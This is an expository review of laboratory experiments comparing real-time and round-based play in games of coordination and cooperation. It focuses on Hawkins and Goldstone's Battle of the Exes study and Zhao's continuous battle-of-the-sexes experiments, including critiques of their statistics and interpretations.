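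Calford (2016), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, describes 60-second games in which the pair earned most if both players entered at 24 seconds, 40% of the way through. In one treatment the minute had 16 decision points, and at each one both players chose at the same time whether to enter. In another they could enter at any moment, but the game froze for several seconds once somebody did. If the other player entered during the pause, the response was immediate on the game clock.

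In rounds, the exact equilibrium is to enter at the first opportunity. With instant responses, a player who enters early gains no lead, so there are many equilibria, including immediate entry and a joint wait until 24 seconds. Virtually everyone entered at the first opportunity in rounds and at around 24 seconds with instant responses. Waiting was only one of the possible equilibria in the second treatment, so players still had to choose it over the others.

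Calford and Oprea then removed the freeze and varied how fast the game ran compared with people's natural reactions. In exact equilibrium, even the shortest reaction lag should bring back immediate entry, because each player gains by entering slightly before the other, so they can't sustain a plan to wait together. People did enter immediately when the lag took up a large part of the game, but when it was a small part, they waited and earned nearly as much as they had with the freeze.

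The exact prediction fails because it assumes that each player knows when the other will enter. A player who doesn't know could wait too long, which gives the other a lead for as long as it takes to react, or enter too early, which loses the profit from waiting together. In a slow game, a reaction takes up little of the total time, so waiting too long loses little and entering too early can lose a lot. In a fast game, the other's lead takes up much more of the total, and entering at once becomes the safer choice. This explains why behaviour changed gradually with the lag, when exact equilibrium predicts no change. Near-equilibria at short lags include both waiting and immediate entry, so Calford's thesis compares several rules for deciding under uncertainty, including minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest.

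### Four people and a shared fund

In all of these experiments, each player had one partner to watch. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2012) tested groups of four. Each member had 25 tokens to keep or put into a shared fund, and every token in the fund paid 0.3 points to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 30 points, compared with 25 if everyone kept everything. Someone who contributed alone lost 70% of what they put in. Some groups adjusted their contributions continuously for ten minutes by moving a slider. Others made ten choices, one a minute, without seeing each other's current choice. Some groups could also chat freely.

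| | Mean share contributed | Median share contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, no chat | 17% | 3% |
| Continuous time, no chat | 29% | 16% |
| Rounds with chat | 48% | 43% |
| Continuous time with chat | 75% | 100% |

Without chat, contributions in continuous time declined over the ten minutes, much as they do in rounds. Each of these two treatments had only five groups, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from continuous time, but it does rule out one nearly as large as the change from rounds to continuous time in Friedman and Oprea's dilemma. With chat, the median contribution in continuous time rose to the maximum almost at once and stayed there. The mean was only 75% because some members gave much less.

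Oprea and colleagues blame a coordination problem. In a pair, a brief move to cooperate is clearly meant for the partner. In a group of four, the others may see the same move as a request to give more, assume that somebody else should respond, or wait to see who does. Punishment is also hard to coordinate, because the three others have to agree on when and how much to cut their contributions, and a cut hurts everyone in the group.

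The players' movements support this explanation. Without chat, the average player in continuous time moved the slider by a total of 796 tokens in ten minutes, enough to cross its whole range about 32 times. With chat, the total fell to 207. In rounds, chat raised the total from 31 to 70 because it drew players away from consistently giving nothing. Groups limited to simple messages, which players sent by clicking on another player's colour or on phrases such as "go left" and "stay still", did not contribute significantly more than groups without any messages.

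Besides helping people coordinate, chat lets them make promises and feel part of a team. But the chat logs suggest that real-time play strengthened agreements once groups had made them. In continuous time, members almost never broke an agreement that all four had joined, and if someone did, pressure from the others soon restored it. Agreements among only three members usually collapsed. In rounds, groups broke two of the three four-person agreements they had made before the final stage. Some of the less successful groups in continuous time had tried a complicated rotation in which members took turns keeping tokens while the others contributed.

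The four-person groups were larger than Friedman and Oprea's pairs and also had a slider instead of two choices. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) separated these two differences in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*. They ran continuous prisoner's dilemmas with two, three, four, six and nine players, and kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and acting alone the same for every group size. With just two choices, cooperation averaged 57% in pairs but only 13% in groups of nine. Groups of two and three often got everyone to cooperate, while larger ones rarely did. Since the payoff from defecting alone had not changed, they attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who won't cooperate.

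Cooperation was much lower with a slider, even in pairs. A slider could let people build trust by raising their contributions gradually, but few were willing to go first. The slider may therefore partly explain the disappointing result in the public-goods experiment. Martínez-Martínez and Normann ran no sessions in rounds, so their data cannot show whether real-time play becomes less useful as groups grow, only that it does not prevent cooperation from declining.

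### From dilemmas to coordination games

Among coordination games, these findings should transfer most easily to the stag hunt. In the dilemma, the second player usually followed the first into cooperation, even though it meant giving up an immediate gain. In the stag hunt, a player who follows a partner to stag earns more immediately, so following should be easier.

Leading can require a larger sacrifice, though. In Friedman and Oprea's hardest version, the leader gave up 8 points a minute for the chance of earning 2 more than before, a sacrifice four times the possible gain. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 400 and 450, the leader gives up eight times the possible gain. The expectation also applies mainly to pairs. A minimum-effort group has the same trouble as the four contributors, because one member's move has little effect unless everybody follows.

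Some older evidence suggests that real-time play raises contributions in a public-goods game mainly when the game contains a coordination problem. Oprea and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Dorsey in which people could revise their contributions as they watched each other, but only the final amounts counted. Being able to revise did little in the standard game, where giving nothing is always best for the individual, but it raised contributions when the group received the good only if the total reached a threshold. With a threshold, a contribution can pay for itself if the others give enough, so the players had a good equilibrium to coordinate on.

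The battle of the sexes and the Battle of the Exes are less like the dilemma than the timing game is. In the dilemma, mutual cooperation pays both players equally at every moment, and in the timing game, the best time to enter the market was the same for both. Once a pair had found the good outcome, it could stay there. The Battle of the Exes has no such outcome, and quick responses don't settle whose turn it is to get the larger payoff.

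Friedman and Oprea raised this difficulty in a footnote. If a lone defector earned more than 20 points in their game, a pair would do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. At 24 points, for example, taking turns would earn each player an average of 12 instead of 10. They wrote that players in rounds might manage this by swapping roles each round, but that it could be harder in continuous time.

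## The Battle of the Exes experiment

The Battle of the Exes is the kind of game Friedman and Oprea's footnote was about, one whose best fair outcome is a pattern over time. Hawkins and Goldstone let some pairs watch each other and change course in real time, but kept separate rounds, so every pair could still use the rounds to time their turns. Players who could change course collided about half as often as those who could not. Whether they also settled into steadier habits depended on how much the better coffee shop was worth, which is much harder to interpret.

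### Two ways of walking to a target

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and matched them into 284 pairs as they arrived. Hawkins (2015), in *Conducting real-time multiplayer experiments on the web*, had already described the software that connected them. Each player steered a coloured triangle. The triangles started at opposite ends of a small virtual world, about 120 pixels from each of two targets, one at the top and one at the bottom. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes games and 4 cents in the high-stakes games. The computer randomly assigned the targets' positions in every round.

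In the "dynamic" condition, a round began with a three-second countdown, while players could secretly choose a first destination. The triangles then moved 10 pixels every 0.67 seconds, so a direct trip took about 12 steps, or eight seconds. Players could click on a new destination at any time, and both screens showed the new heading immediately. In the "ballistic" condition, each player clicked on a target without seeing the other's choice. Once both had chosen, the triangles moved to their targets at the same speed, and neither player could change course.

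Each target had a thin ring around it. If a player reached a target while any part of the other player's triangle was inside the ring, the round was a tie and neither earned anything. Otherwise the player who arrived earned that target's payoff, and the other automatically earned the other payoff, wherever they were. This made it easy to give way late, because a player who had gone most of the way to the better target only had to be outside the ring when the other arrived, and didn't have to cross the screen to the worse target.

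The dynamic condition therefore offered most of the expected benefits of real-time play, while pairs could still swap places between rounds without losing anything.

Low-stakes pairs played 60 rounds and high-stakes pairs 50, which brought their possible earnings closer together. A pair that never collided earned $1.80 at low stakes and $2.50 at high stakes. The screen showed how many rounds remained.

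The analysis covers 223 pairs. Hawkins and Goldstone left out pairs in which someone quit early or sat idle for five or more rounds. Quitting was about equally common in all four conditions. The rule about idle players can hardly have affected the ballistic pairs, because a ballistic round did not start until both players had clicked. In the dynamic condition, an idle player collected whatever payoff the other left behind, so dropping these pairs may have made dynamic play look a little fairer than it was. Hawkins and Goldstone also advertised each condition as a separate batch of tasks, so the groups could have differed in who was online at the time.

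### Half as many collisions

A pair loses money only when it ties, so its efficiency also shows how often it tied. An efficiency of 0.84, for example, means that 16% of rounds ended in a tie.

| Condition | Pairs | Efficiency | Rounds ending in a tie | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, dynamic | 69 | 0.84 | 16% | 0.69 |
| High stakes, ballistic | 56 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.51 |
| Low stakes, dynamic | 46 | 0.84 | 16% | 0.69 |
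| Low stakes, ballistic | 52 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.62 |

At high stakes, dynamic pairs tied in about 8 of their 50 rounds and ballistic pairs in 15 or 16. At low stakes, dynamic pairs tied in about 10 of 60 rounds and ballistic pairs in about 18. Being able to change course was worth about 19 cents per player at high stakes and 13 cents at low stakes.

Both differences are well beyond what chance would produce. Hawkins and Goldstone compared the pairs' ranks instead of their averages because the scores did not follow a bell curve. Their test statistics imply that a randomly chosen dynamic pair was more efficient than a randomly chosen ballistic pair about 73% of the time at high stakes and 69% at low stakes, counting ties as half. The advantage was substantial, but many ballistic pairs still did better than many dynamic ones.

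Raising the stakes made no significant difference to efficiency in either condition. The ballistic pairs tied about half as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, and less often than if both players had chosen by tossing a coin, so many of them must have coordinated somehow. The web page *Repeated battle of the sexes* records 13 informal six-round games with the low-stakes payoffs. Players averaged 5.42 points, 60% of what they would have earned with perfect coordination. The sample is too small to prove much, but the average suggests that pairs do better than guessing within a few rounds and then improve slowly.

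Dynamic play still fell well short of what is possible. Lau and Mui's ideal players lose only a round or two before they start alternating. The dynamic pairs lost 8 to 10 rounds, even though both players could usually see a collision coming for several seconds. This may be partly because a player who expects the other to give way at the last moment does best to keep going, so if both expect this, they collide even though they can see each other.

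### How evenly the pairs shared

To measure fairness, Hawkins and Goldstone counted how often each player got the higher payoff and divided the smaller count by the larger. A pair scores 1 if both players got it equally often and 0 if only one player ever got it. In a 50-round game with 8 ties, a pair that splits the other 42 rounds 25 to 17 scores 0.68.

High-stakes ballistic pairs were significantly less fair than dynamic pairs at either level of stakes. At low stakes, the gap between 0.62 and 0.69 could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between the two ballistic groups. So the evidence that real-time play makes outcomes fairer comes from the high-stakes games.

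Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Coordination Gap* that a fairness ratio also needs a benchmark. The ratio ignores order, so a pair gets the highest score whether the players swap every round or one has the better target for the first half of the game and the other for the second. It can also be high by chance. In their simulations of a related game with a single prize, learning agents often scored above 0.9 on fairness while taking turns less regularly than agents that moved at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues list Hawkins and Goldstone's study among those that did not consistently report what random play would score.

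Two players who guess with the mixed-equilibrium odds at high stakes avoid a tie in about 16 of 50 rounds, and chance decides who gets the higher payoff each time. Their fairness averages about 0.70, almost the same as the dynamic pairs' 0.69. The dynamic pairs were clearly not guessing, because guessers would have tied far more often. But their score is no evidence that they had found a fair arrangement. If a coin had decided who got the higher payoff in each of 42 rounds without a tie, fairness would have averaged about 0.79.

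The high-stakes ballistic score of 0.51 is more informative because it is well below what chance alone would give. In many of these pairs, one player must have repeatedly got the better target. The scores also formed two clusters to varying degrees, as expected if some pairs shared and others had a dominant player. Real-time play seems to have made one-sided outcomes less common at high stakes without eliminating them.

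Hawkins and Goldstone don't explain why, but the rules suggest a reason. A ballistic player who challenges a dominant partner has to commit to the better target for the whole round, and gives up a guaranteed cent if the partner goes there too. A dynamic player can make the same challenge with little risk of losing the cent, because they can head for the better target, see whether the partner gives way, and turn to the other target in time if not.

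### Measuring how settled a pair is

Efficiency and fairness are totals over the whole game. To find out whether pairs had settled into a habit, Hawkins and Goldstone measured how well one round predicts the next, using a quantity from information theory called surprisal. If an event has probability *p*, its surprisal is

−log *p*.

An event that was certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, and less likely events have higher values. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit. Hawkins and Goldstone estimated how likely each event was to follow the one before, then averaged the surprisal over the game. A low average means that behaviour was stable.

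The result depends on what counts as an event, which could be who got the higher payoff in a round or where one of the players went. The table shows three imaginary pairs over eight rounds, with the better target at the top in rounds 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. The digits show which player got the higher payoff, and the letters show whether player 1 went to the top (T) or the bottom (B). The surprisal values, in bits, use probabilities estimated from each string itself.

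| Habit | Who got more | Surprisal | Where player 1 went | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 12121212 | 0 | TBBBTTBB | 0.86 |
| Player 1 always goes to the top, player 2 to the bottom | 11211221 | 0.96 | TTTTTTTT | 0 |
| Player 1 always gets the better target | 11111111 | 0 | TTBTTBBT | 0.96 |

When a pair takes turns, its record of payoffs is perfectly regular, but its record of places looks erratic. The opposite is true for a pair that uses the location of the better target as a public signal. Hawkins and Goldstone calculated the surprisal of both records and kept the lower value for each pair, so that neither convention was penalized. One slip in an otherwise perfect alternation, such as 12121121, raises the surprisal from 0 to 0.46 bits.

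As the last row shows, a pair in which one player always wins is as stable by this measure as a pair that takes turns. Stability measures how predictable a pair had become, regardless of whether its arrangement was fair.

| Average surprisal | Dynamic | Ballistic |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Low stakes | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Behaviour was more stable in real-time play at high stakes and less stable at low stakes, and both differences were statistically significant. The two dynamic groups also differed significantly from each other, but the two ballistic groups did not. The difference between the dynamic groups was about as large as the difference in surprisal between a pair that keeps to a simple two-way pattern in 87% of rounds (about 0.56 bits) and a pair that keeps to it in 80% (about 0.72 bits), if both break the pattern at random.

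One sentence in the paper mistakenly reports the highest surprisal for high-stakes dynamic pairs and the lowest for low-stakes dynamic pairs. The caption of a supplementary graph of cumulative distributions would agree with that sentence if the curves were drawn in the usual way. But the averages, the tests, the main figure's caption and the abstract all show the opposite, and the paper's whole argument depends on that opposite result.

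A later paper, *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020), compared simulated agents with the human data and gave the average surprisal of the low-stakes dynamic pairs as 0.61 instead of 0.71. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's other averages for the human pairs match the original to within 0.01, and it repeats the original conclusion without mentioning any disagreement. If 0.61 were correct, dynamic and ballistic pairs would have been equally stable at low stakes, and half of the original study's most striking result would disappear. Hawkins and Goldstone published their data and code, so anyone can check the number.

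Ballistic pairs also followed the location signal more often than dynamic pairs did. This convention suits people who have to choose without seeing each other's moves. It needs no real-time contact, and each player can keep clicking on the same spot without remembering whose turn it is. The convention is fair only in the long run, since luck decides how often the better target appears on each side. Still, two players who followed it perfectly for 50 rounds would average about 0.81 on fairness, so it can't account for the low score of the high-stakes ballistic pairs.

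### Disputes on the way to the target

The two dynamic groups tied equally often and shared about equally well, but one was much more predictable than the other. To understand this difference, Hawkins and Goldstone looked at what happened within each round. When both players head for the better target, one of them often turns away before the end. They called the time at which this happens the peel-off time and used it to measure how long the dispute lasted, as a share of the round. It is 0 if the players set off towards different targets, 0.5 if one gives way halfway, and 1 if neither does.

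Peel-off times should fall once a pair has a convention, because both players then know from the start where to go. This holds whether the players take turns, they use the location signal, or one of them has given up competing. At high stakes, peel-off times started higher than at low stakes but fell faster. They dropped below the low-stakes times about 20% of the way through the game, around round 10 of 50 or round 12 of 60, and stayed lower. In the last few rounds, peel-off times rose again at low stakes but not at high stakes.

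Larger prizes alone could explain why the early disputes lasted longer. A player who turns away gets 1 cent. A player who keeps going gets 2 cents at low stakes or 4 cents at high stakes if the other turns away, and nothing otherwise. Keeping going therefore earns more on average when the chance that the other will turn away is above 50% at low stakes, or above 25% at high stakes.

The statistical support for the crossing is weaker than it looks. Hawkins and Goldstone compared the first 14% of rounds with those after the first 26%, leaving a gap around the point where the curves had crossed. They chose this point from the same data, so we would expect one curve to be higher before it and the other after it. They found the same result with wider gaps, but these were centred on the same point.

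The tests also treat every round as an independent observation. The 795 early rounds and 4,384 later ones came from only 115 pairs, and rounds played by the same pair are likely to resemble each other, so the differences look more certain than they are. The early difference was also small. If one early round were picked at random from each group, the high-stakes dispute would be longer only about 55% of the time, again counting ties as half.

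The later difference fits the surprisal results and is easier to believe, but its interpretation also depends on the ties. The high-stakes pairs were not more efficient overall, as they should have been if they had avoided many more collisions in the later rounds, which made up about three-quarters of the game. The low-stakes pairs seem to have kept disputing the better target but settled most of the disputes before anyone reached it.

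This did not reduce their payoffs, which depended only on how the round ended. With flow payoffs, which accumulate throughout the round, pairs at low stakes would have had a much stronger reason to agree in advance.

### Social canalization

Hawkins and Goldstone explain the pattern by analogy with two ideas in biology. The first is genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger becomes inherited. When experimenters exposed fruit-fly embryos to ether, some of the flies developed a second thorax. After 20 generations of breeding from these flies, some of the descendants developed one without ether. In the game, disputes within a round correspond to an individual's development, and the habits a pair carries from round to round correspond to genes. At high stakes, players first fought over the better target in real time, and these fights led them to a convention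 that made further fights unnecessary.

The other idea is canalization, which refers to how reliably organisms develop a trait despite differences in their genes and surroundings. If development reliably produces a useful trait anyway, genes are under less pressure to specify it. Hawkins and Goldstone think something similar happened at low stakes. Players who can avoid a collision by swerving have little need for a convention, much as pedestrians in a busy market manage without rules about who passes on which side. Drivers, who have far more to lose, do have such rules. On this view, real-time play helps people form conventions when the stakes are high and makes conventions unnecessary when the stakes are low.

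This account would explain why real-time play at low stakes led to fewer collisions but less predictable behaviour. It also gives a reason not to treat stability as good in itself, since two people who can easily avoid each other every day may gain nothing from having a rule.

But Hawkins and Goldstone offered this explanation as a conjecture after seeing the results. Beforehand, they had predicted that real-time play would reduce ties, suggested that conflict within rounds might push players towards conventions, and written that it was unclear how the effect of real-time play would depend on the stakes. Their explanation allows real-time play to either increase or reduce stability, depending on the stakes. Testing it would require knowing in advance the stakes at which the change should occur, and two levels can't show that. Intermediate payoffs might reveal a gradual trend, a sudden switch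 or no clear pattern. The two levels also differed in the number of rounds, although this is unlikely to matter much.

Freire and colleagues simulated a wider range of payoffs, with the better target worth 1 to 32 times as much as the worse one. As the gap grew, their agents relied more on learned strategies and less on swerving. The researchers present this as a prediction for future experiments with people. They built their model to reproduce the original human results, so the simulation can't count as independent support.

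The high-stakes ballistic pairs show that pressure to coordinate is not enough by itself to produce a stable convention. They had as much to gain from a convention as the high-stakes dynamic pairs, and they needed one more because they couldn't swerve, yet they were no more stable than the low-stakes ballistic pairs. This result fits the account if pairs under pressure form conventions through real-time disputes. A player who sees the partner hold on until the last second and then give way, which a hidden click can't show, may feel obliged to give way next time. Hawkins and Goldstone didn't test whether late concessions had this effect, though their data might allow it.

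A simpler explanation is that people may care more about taking regular turns when the inequality is larger, and real-time play may make turns easier to arrange. At high stakes, a player who always gives way over 50 rounds earns 50 cents while the partner earns $2.00. At low stakes, the amounts over 60 rounds are 60 cents and $1.20. Together, these effects would make behaviour more stable at high stakes without any role for fights early in the game. They don't explain as readily why dynamic pairs were less stable than ballistic ones at low stakes, which is the result that the canalization account explains best.

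The biological analogy suggests a better test, since the crucial observation in the fruit-fly experiment was that the second thorax appeared without ether. Pairs could similarly play dynamically for 30 rounds and then, without warning, lose the ability to change course. If the high-stakes pairs had formed a convention, they should still collide rarely, while the low-stakes pairs, who had relied on swerving, should start to collide much more often. Hawkins and Goldstone did not run this condition.

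They point to an experiment by Garrod and Doherty, in which people in a communication game eventually formed stronger conventions if they kept changing partners than if they stayed with the same one. They regard changing partners as a form of pressure, like high stakes. The comparison is loose, because Garrod and Doherty varied who played with whom, not the stakes. Their experiment does raise the question of how changing partners would affect play in the Battle of the Exes, where every pair stayed together. Strangers who met for one round could not take turns, because neither would know what had happened to the other in the previous round.

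### What the dynamic condition changed

The result about ties is the most secure in the paper, but it does not isolate one cause. Dynamic players could see where their partner was heading and could also change their own destination. Seeing the partner's heading helps only a player who can respond, but one response might be enough. If one player had to commit early and the other could watch before choosing, most collisions should disappear without any back and forth. In that case, continuous adjustment would add little.

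The start of the round also differed. Dynamic players had three seconds to pick a first destination, or could set off without one, whereas ballistic players could think until both had clicked. Having less time to think might have led dynamic players to start with more disputes. Dynamic pairs still tied less often, so this difference probably narrowed the gap in ties rather than causing it.

Hawkins and Goldstone compare their finding with Friedman and Oprea's because people in both experiments avoided the inefficient outcome more often when they interacted in real time. But Hawkins and Goldstone's players could use rounds to organise their turns, and they lost nothing in a dispute that ended in time. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would coordinate if they had no rounds and lost something in every dispute.

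The evidence also comes from a single experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues review later studies of the two-player Battle of the Exes, most of which use simulated agents, sometimes checked against the original human data. None of the studies they describe repeats the comparison with new pairs of people. The reduction in ties was large and similar at both levels of stakes, so it would probably reappear in a replication. The effect of stakes on stability is far less certain until someone tests it with new pairs and more than two payoffs.

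## Battle of the sexes with continuous payoffs

The real-time pairs in the Battle of the Exes could still swap places between rounds, and a dispute didn't reduce their earnings if they settled it in time. Zhao removed both advantages by using a battle of the sexes in which earnings built up continuously and nothing marked the end of a turn. Two experiments on this game gave conflicting results. In the 2018 experiment, pairs coordinated far better in continuous time than in rounds. In the 2020 experiment, which used longer games and separate groups of players, pairs coordinated no better in continuous time and were less than half as likely to take turns.

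### Sixty-second games

In the 2018 experiment, 38 players each played 36 games of 60 seconds, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Half the games ran in continuous time, with the screen updating every 50 milliseconds. The other games were each divided into ten six-second rounds. At an equilibrium, the player who preferred it earned 400 and the other earned 280, 160 or 40, depending on the version of the game.

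Zhao left out the first 12 games and the first 12 seconds of every later game to exclude early learning. The table covers the games in which players chose between two actions.

| Payoffs at an equilibrium | At an equilibrium, continuous | At an equilibrium, rounds | Both insisting, continuous | Both insisting, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 280 | 82% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| 400 and 160 | 78% | 60% | 19% | 31% |
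| 400 and 40 | 71% | 53% | 27% | 38% |

Pairs playing in rounds were at an equilibrium only slightly more than half the time, which is how often two people tossing coins would be. Continuous time raised the figure by about 20 percentage points in every version. In the rest of the games, players used a slider to choose any mixture of the two actions. This made coordination harder, but pairs were still at an equilibrium more often in continuous time (35% to 49% of the time) than in rounds (16% to 30%). Zhao thinks players often moved the slider only part of the way, which gave their partners too little reason to follow.

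The difference is statistically significant, but probably less certain than the tests indicate. They allow for repeated observations of the same pair, but the 456 pairings came from only 38 people, each of whom appeared in 24 pairings. Still, a gap this large in all three versions, with and without the slider, is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhao also concluded that more pairs alternated in continuous time, although this difference was not significant. A pair counted as alternating if it spent at least three-quarters of the time at an equilibrium and at least three-eighths at each of the two. The regression estimates imply that 33% of two-action pairs met this standard in continuous time, compared with 22% in rounds. Most of the extra coordination favoured one player, because the share of pairs that coordinated but divided the time unevenly grew more, from 13% to 36%.

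Swapping also lowered payoffs, as expected. Once settled, continuous-time pairs earned about 93% of the maximum, compared with 99% or more for pairs playing in rounds. The loss was probably larger for pairs that swapped often, because the average includes pairs that never swapped, and Zhao counted a pair as settled only if it spent over 90% of the remaining time at an equilibrium.

### Two-minute games

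In 2020, Zhao ran a larger experiment online with 84 people. This time 40 played only in continuous time and 44 only in rounds. Each played 12 games with the same three sets of payoffs, again with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Every game lasted two minutes, and the games played in rounds were divided into 20 rounds of six seconds.

| Time at an equilibrium | Continuous | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
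| 400 and 280 | 68% | 71% |
| 400 and 160 | 66% | 69% |
| 400 and 40 | 63% | 69% |
| First six games | 67% | 66% |
| Last six games | 64% | 73% |

None of the differences between the two protocols in the first three lines or in payoffs is statistically significant. But while the two groups coordinated equally well in their first six games, only the players in rounds improved after that. This difference in learning is significant, so a longer session might well have given rounds a clear advantage.

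The same thing happened within each game. Pairs in continuous time reached their first equilibrium sooner and began well ahead. Pairs in rounds caught up after about 30 seconds, a quarter of the way through, and led in the second half. Continuous-time pairs showed no sign of learning during the game.

The protocols differed most in how pairs coordinated. Zhao classified a pair as alternating if, during the last minute of a game, it spent at least 80% of the time at an equilibrium and its times at the two equilibria differed by at most 12 seconds, or two rounds. The next table compares these results with those from the 2018 two-action games, where the standards were slightly looser.

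| Share of pairs | 2018, continuous | 2018, rounds | 2020, continuous | 2020, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternated about equally | 33% | 22% | 24% | 53% |
| Coordinated, but divided the time unevenly | 36% | 13% | 23% | 6% |
| Did not coordinate steadily | 31% | 65% | 53% | 41% |

The two experiments differ on whether continuous time makes coordination more common, but in both, pairs that coordinated steadily were more likely to divide the time unevenly between the two equilibria in continuous time than in rounds. About half did so in continuous time in each experiment, compared with about 38% in rounds in 2018 and 10% in 2020. Zhao labels these pairs as staying at one equilibrium, which describes many of them well, though the category also includes pairs that swapped but gave one player much longer turns. Earnings in 2020 were accordingly less equal in continuous time.

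Greater inequality in the payoffs did not make people's play steadier in Zhao's continuous games either, whereas Hawkins and Goldstone's real-time pairs became more predictable when the better prize was worth more. Coordination in Zhao's games was lowest when the payoffs were most unequal, although the decline in 2020 was small enough to be due to chance.

### How pairs changed places

Zhao tracked each time a pair in the 2020 experiment left an equilibrium. The pair could switch directly to the other equilibrium or pass through one of two mismatches. If the lower earner moved first, each player was then choosing their own favourite, and if the higher earner moved first, each was choosing the other's.

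| What happened after a pair left an equilibrium | Continuous | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both players switched together | almost never | 82% |
| They swapped after both had insisted | 61% | 10% |
| They swapped after both had given way | 14% | 2% |
| They did not reach the other equilibrium | 25% | 5% |

In rounds, usually neither player had to move first in a swap, because both could switch for the next round. In continuous time, the player earning less moved first about four times in five, and the partner usually then gave up the better position.

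The payoffs help explain why. When the equilibrium pays 400 and 40, the lower earner gives up only 40 by challenging and doesn't need to trust the partner, while a higher earner who offers the better position gives up 400 and has to trust the partner to return the favour later. If this were the whole reason, challenges would have been much rarer when the lower payoff was 280, because the challenger gave up more, but Zhao found similar behaviour across all three versions.

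Challenges were also a slow way to swap. Zhao's counts imply that mismatches lasted 4.7 seconds on average when both players were insisting, compared with 1.7 seconds when both were giving way. The averages include some long standoffs, but they suggest that pairs would have lost less if the higher earner had moved first. Zhao describes the partner as anticipating the challenge and following, which fits the quick swaps. In the slower ones, the partner may have given up first, and the choices alone do not show whether a player yielded the turn willingly or lost a dispute over it.

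Most pairs also did not find a regular rhythm. In rounds, pairs most often stayed at an equilibrium for exactly one round. In continuous time, stays averaged about eight seconds but varied widely, and no length was clearly the most common. Pairs left an equilibrium about ten times in a two-minute game, and a quarter of these departures achieved nothing.

Stays became even shorter in the last 30 seconds, when players were less willing to remain at the equilibrium their partner preferred. A player who accepts the lower payoff can expect to make up for it later, but less so as the end approaches. Without an agreed turn length, neither player can tell whether there will be another turn. Zhao saw no such effect in rounds, where the partner's turn lasted only six seconds and both players could count how many turns were left.

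### Why the two experiments disagree

Zhao ran no sessions that could separate the possible causes, so any explanation has to be inferred from the designs. The most obvious difference is the length of the games. If pairs playing in rounds need 30 seconds to catch up, they have only half of a 60-second game left to benefit from their better habits, but three-quarters of a two-minute game, so short games favour continuous time.

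However, length alone does not explain enough of the difference. The 2018 figures leave out the first 12 seconds. If pairs in 2018 had learned at the same speed as in 2020, those playing in rounds would have trailed for about 18 of the remaining 48 seconds and been level or ahead for the other 30, so they could hardly have finished about 20 points behind overall. The omission should even have made play in rounds look better, because continuous-time pairs had their biggest lead in the opening seconds in 2020.

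Averaged over the three payoff versions, coordination in rounds rose from 58% in 2018 to 70% in 2020, while coordination in continuous time fell from 77% to 66%. A good explanation has to account for both changes.

In *Gradualism and Spillover Across Time Environments*, Zhao (2023) found that people who had played the battle of the sexes in rounds did better when they moved to continuous time, while those who started in continuous time did worse when they moved to rounds. Players seem to carry their habits with them, and the habit of alternating is easier to pick up in rounds.

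The order of games in 2018 would have produced these effects. Players began with six games in rounds, followed by twelve in continuous time, twelve in rounds and six in continuous time. Zhao dropped the first twelve games, so all the remaining games in rounds came after twelve games in continuous time, and half of the remaining continuous games came directly after twelve games in rounds. On this account, the design made rounds look worse and continuous time look better than either would have alone.

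The players' moves fit this explanation for rounds. When a two-action pair was at one equilibrium, it moved to the other in the next round about 30% of the time in 2018 and about 69% of the time in 2020. The 2020 players also had far more uninterrupted practice. They played 240 consecutive rounds of the same kind of game, with only the payoffs changing, while the 2018 players played 90 two-action rounds in total, interrupted by slider games and continuous play.

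In continuous time, when both players insisted, the mismatch lasted about 1.5 to 2.3 seconds on average in 2018, depending on the payoffs, and 4.7 seconds in 2020. People who had practised in rounds may have expected to swap and given way sooner. But a longer game also makes winning a dispute early more valuable, because the winner may keep the better position for longer. Either effect would lower coordination in 2020, and the data are not enough to distinguish them.

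*Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Cheng and Zhao, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in a prisoner's dilemma. People who had played in continuous time cooperated more when they later played in rounds, while experience of rounds did not reduce cooperation in continuous time. In both games, people seem to benefit from starting in the protocol where the good pattern is easier to discover, which is continuous time for cooperation in the dilemma and rounds for taking turns.

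The 2020 experiment better shows what each protocol does on its own, because no participant played both. The 2018 result may still hold for people who regularly switch between the two, or for encounters that last only a minute. Running short and long games with separate groups for each protocol would show how much of the difference between the results comes from game length and how much from mixed experience.

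### A shared beat

If pairs in continuous time struggle because they have no common unit for their turns, giving them one should help. The hybrid protocol in Zhao's 2021 article added a signal to continuous play that did not affect payoffs, and it greatly improved both coordination and alternation.

This is the most direct evidence about the missing clock, because players could still move at any moment, still needed time to react, and had the same incentives to share or insist. The signal is weaker than the traffic light in Crawford's example, which shows each driver whether to go or stop. A regular beat only helps players time their swaps, so they still have to settle who goes first. Continuous-time pairs were already good at this, since they reached a first equilibrium quickly.

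A beat that both players can anticipate should also reduce the time lost in each swap. If both move on the beat, they lose only the difference between their reaction times instead of a full reaction time. This would give them some of the advantage of rounds without the six-second wait to correct a mistake. Zhao had already made a similar suggestion in the dissertation, which was to find the first equilibrium in continuous time and then switch to rounds to take turns.

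It is still uncertain how the signal worked, because players who see a regular signal with no other purpose may conclude that the experimenter wants them to act when it appears. Giving each player a private signal at a different time would help to check this. If players need a shared clock, private signals should have little effect, but if they only need a reminder to swap, the signals should still raise the number of attempts.

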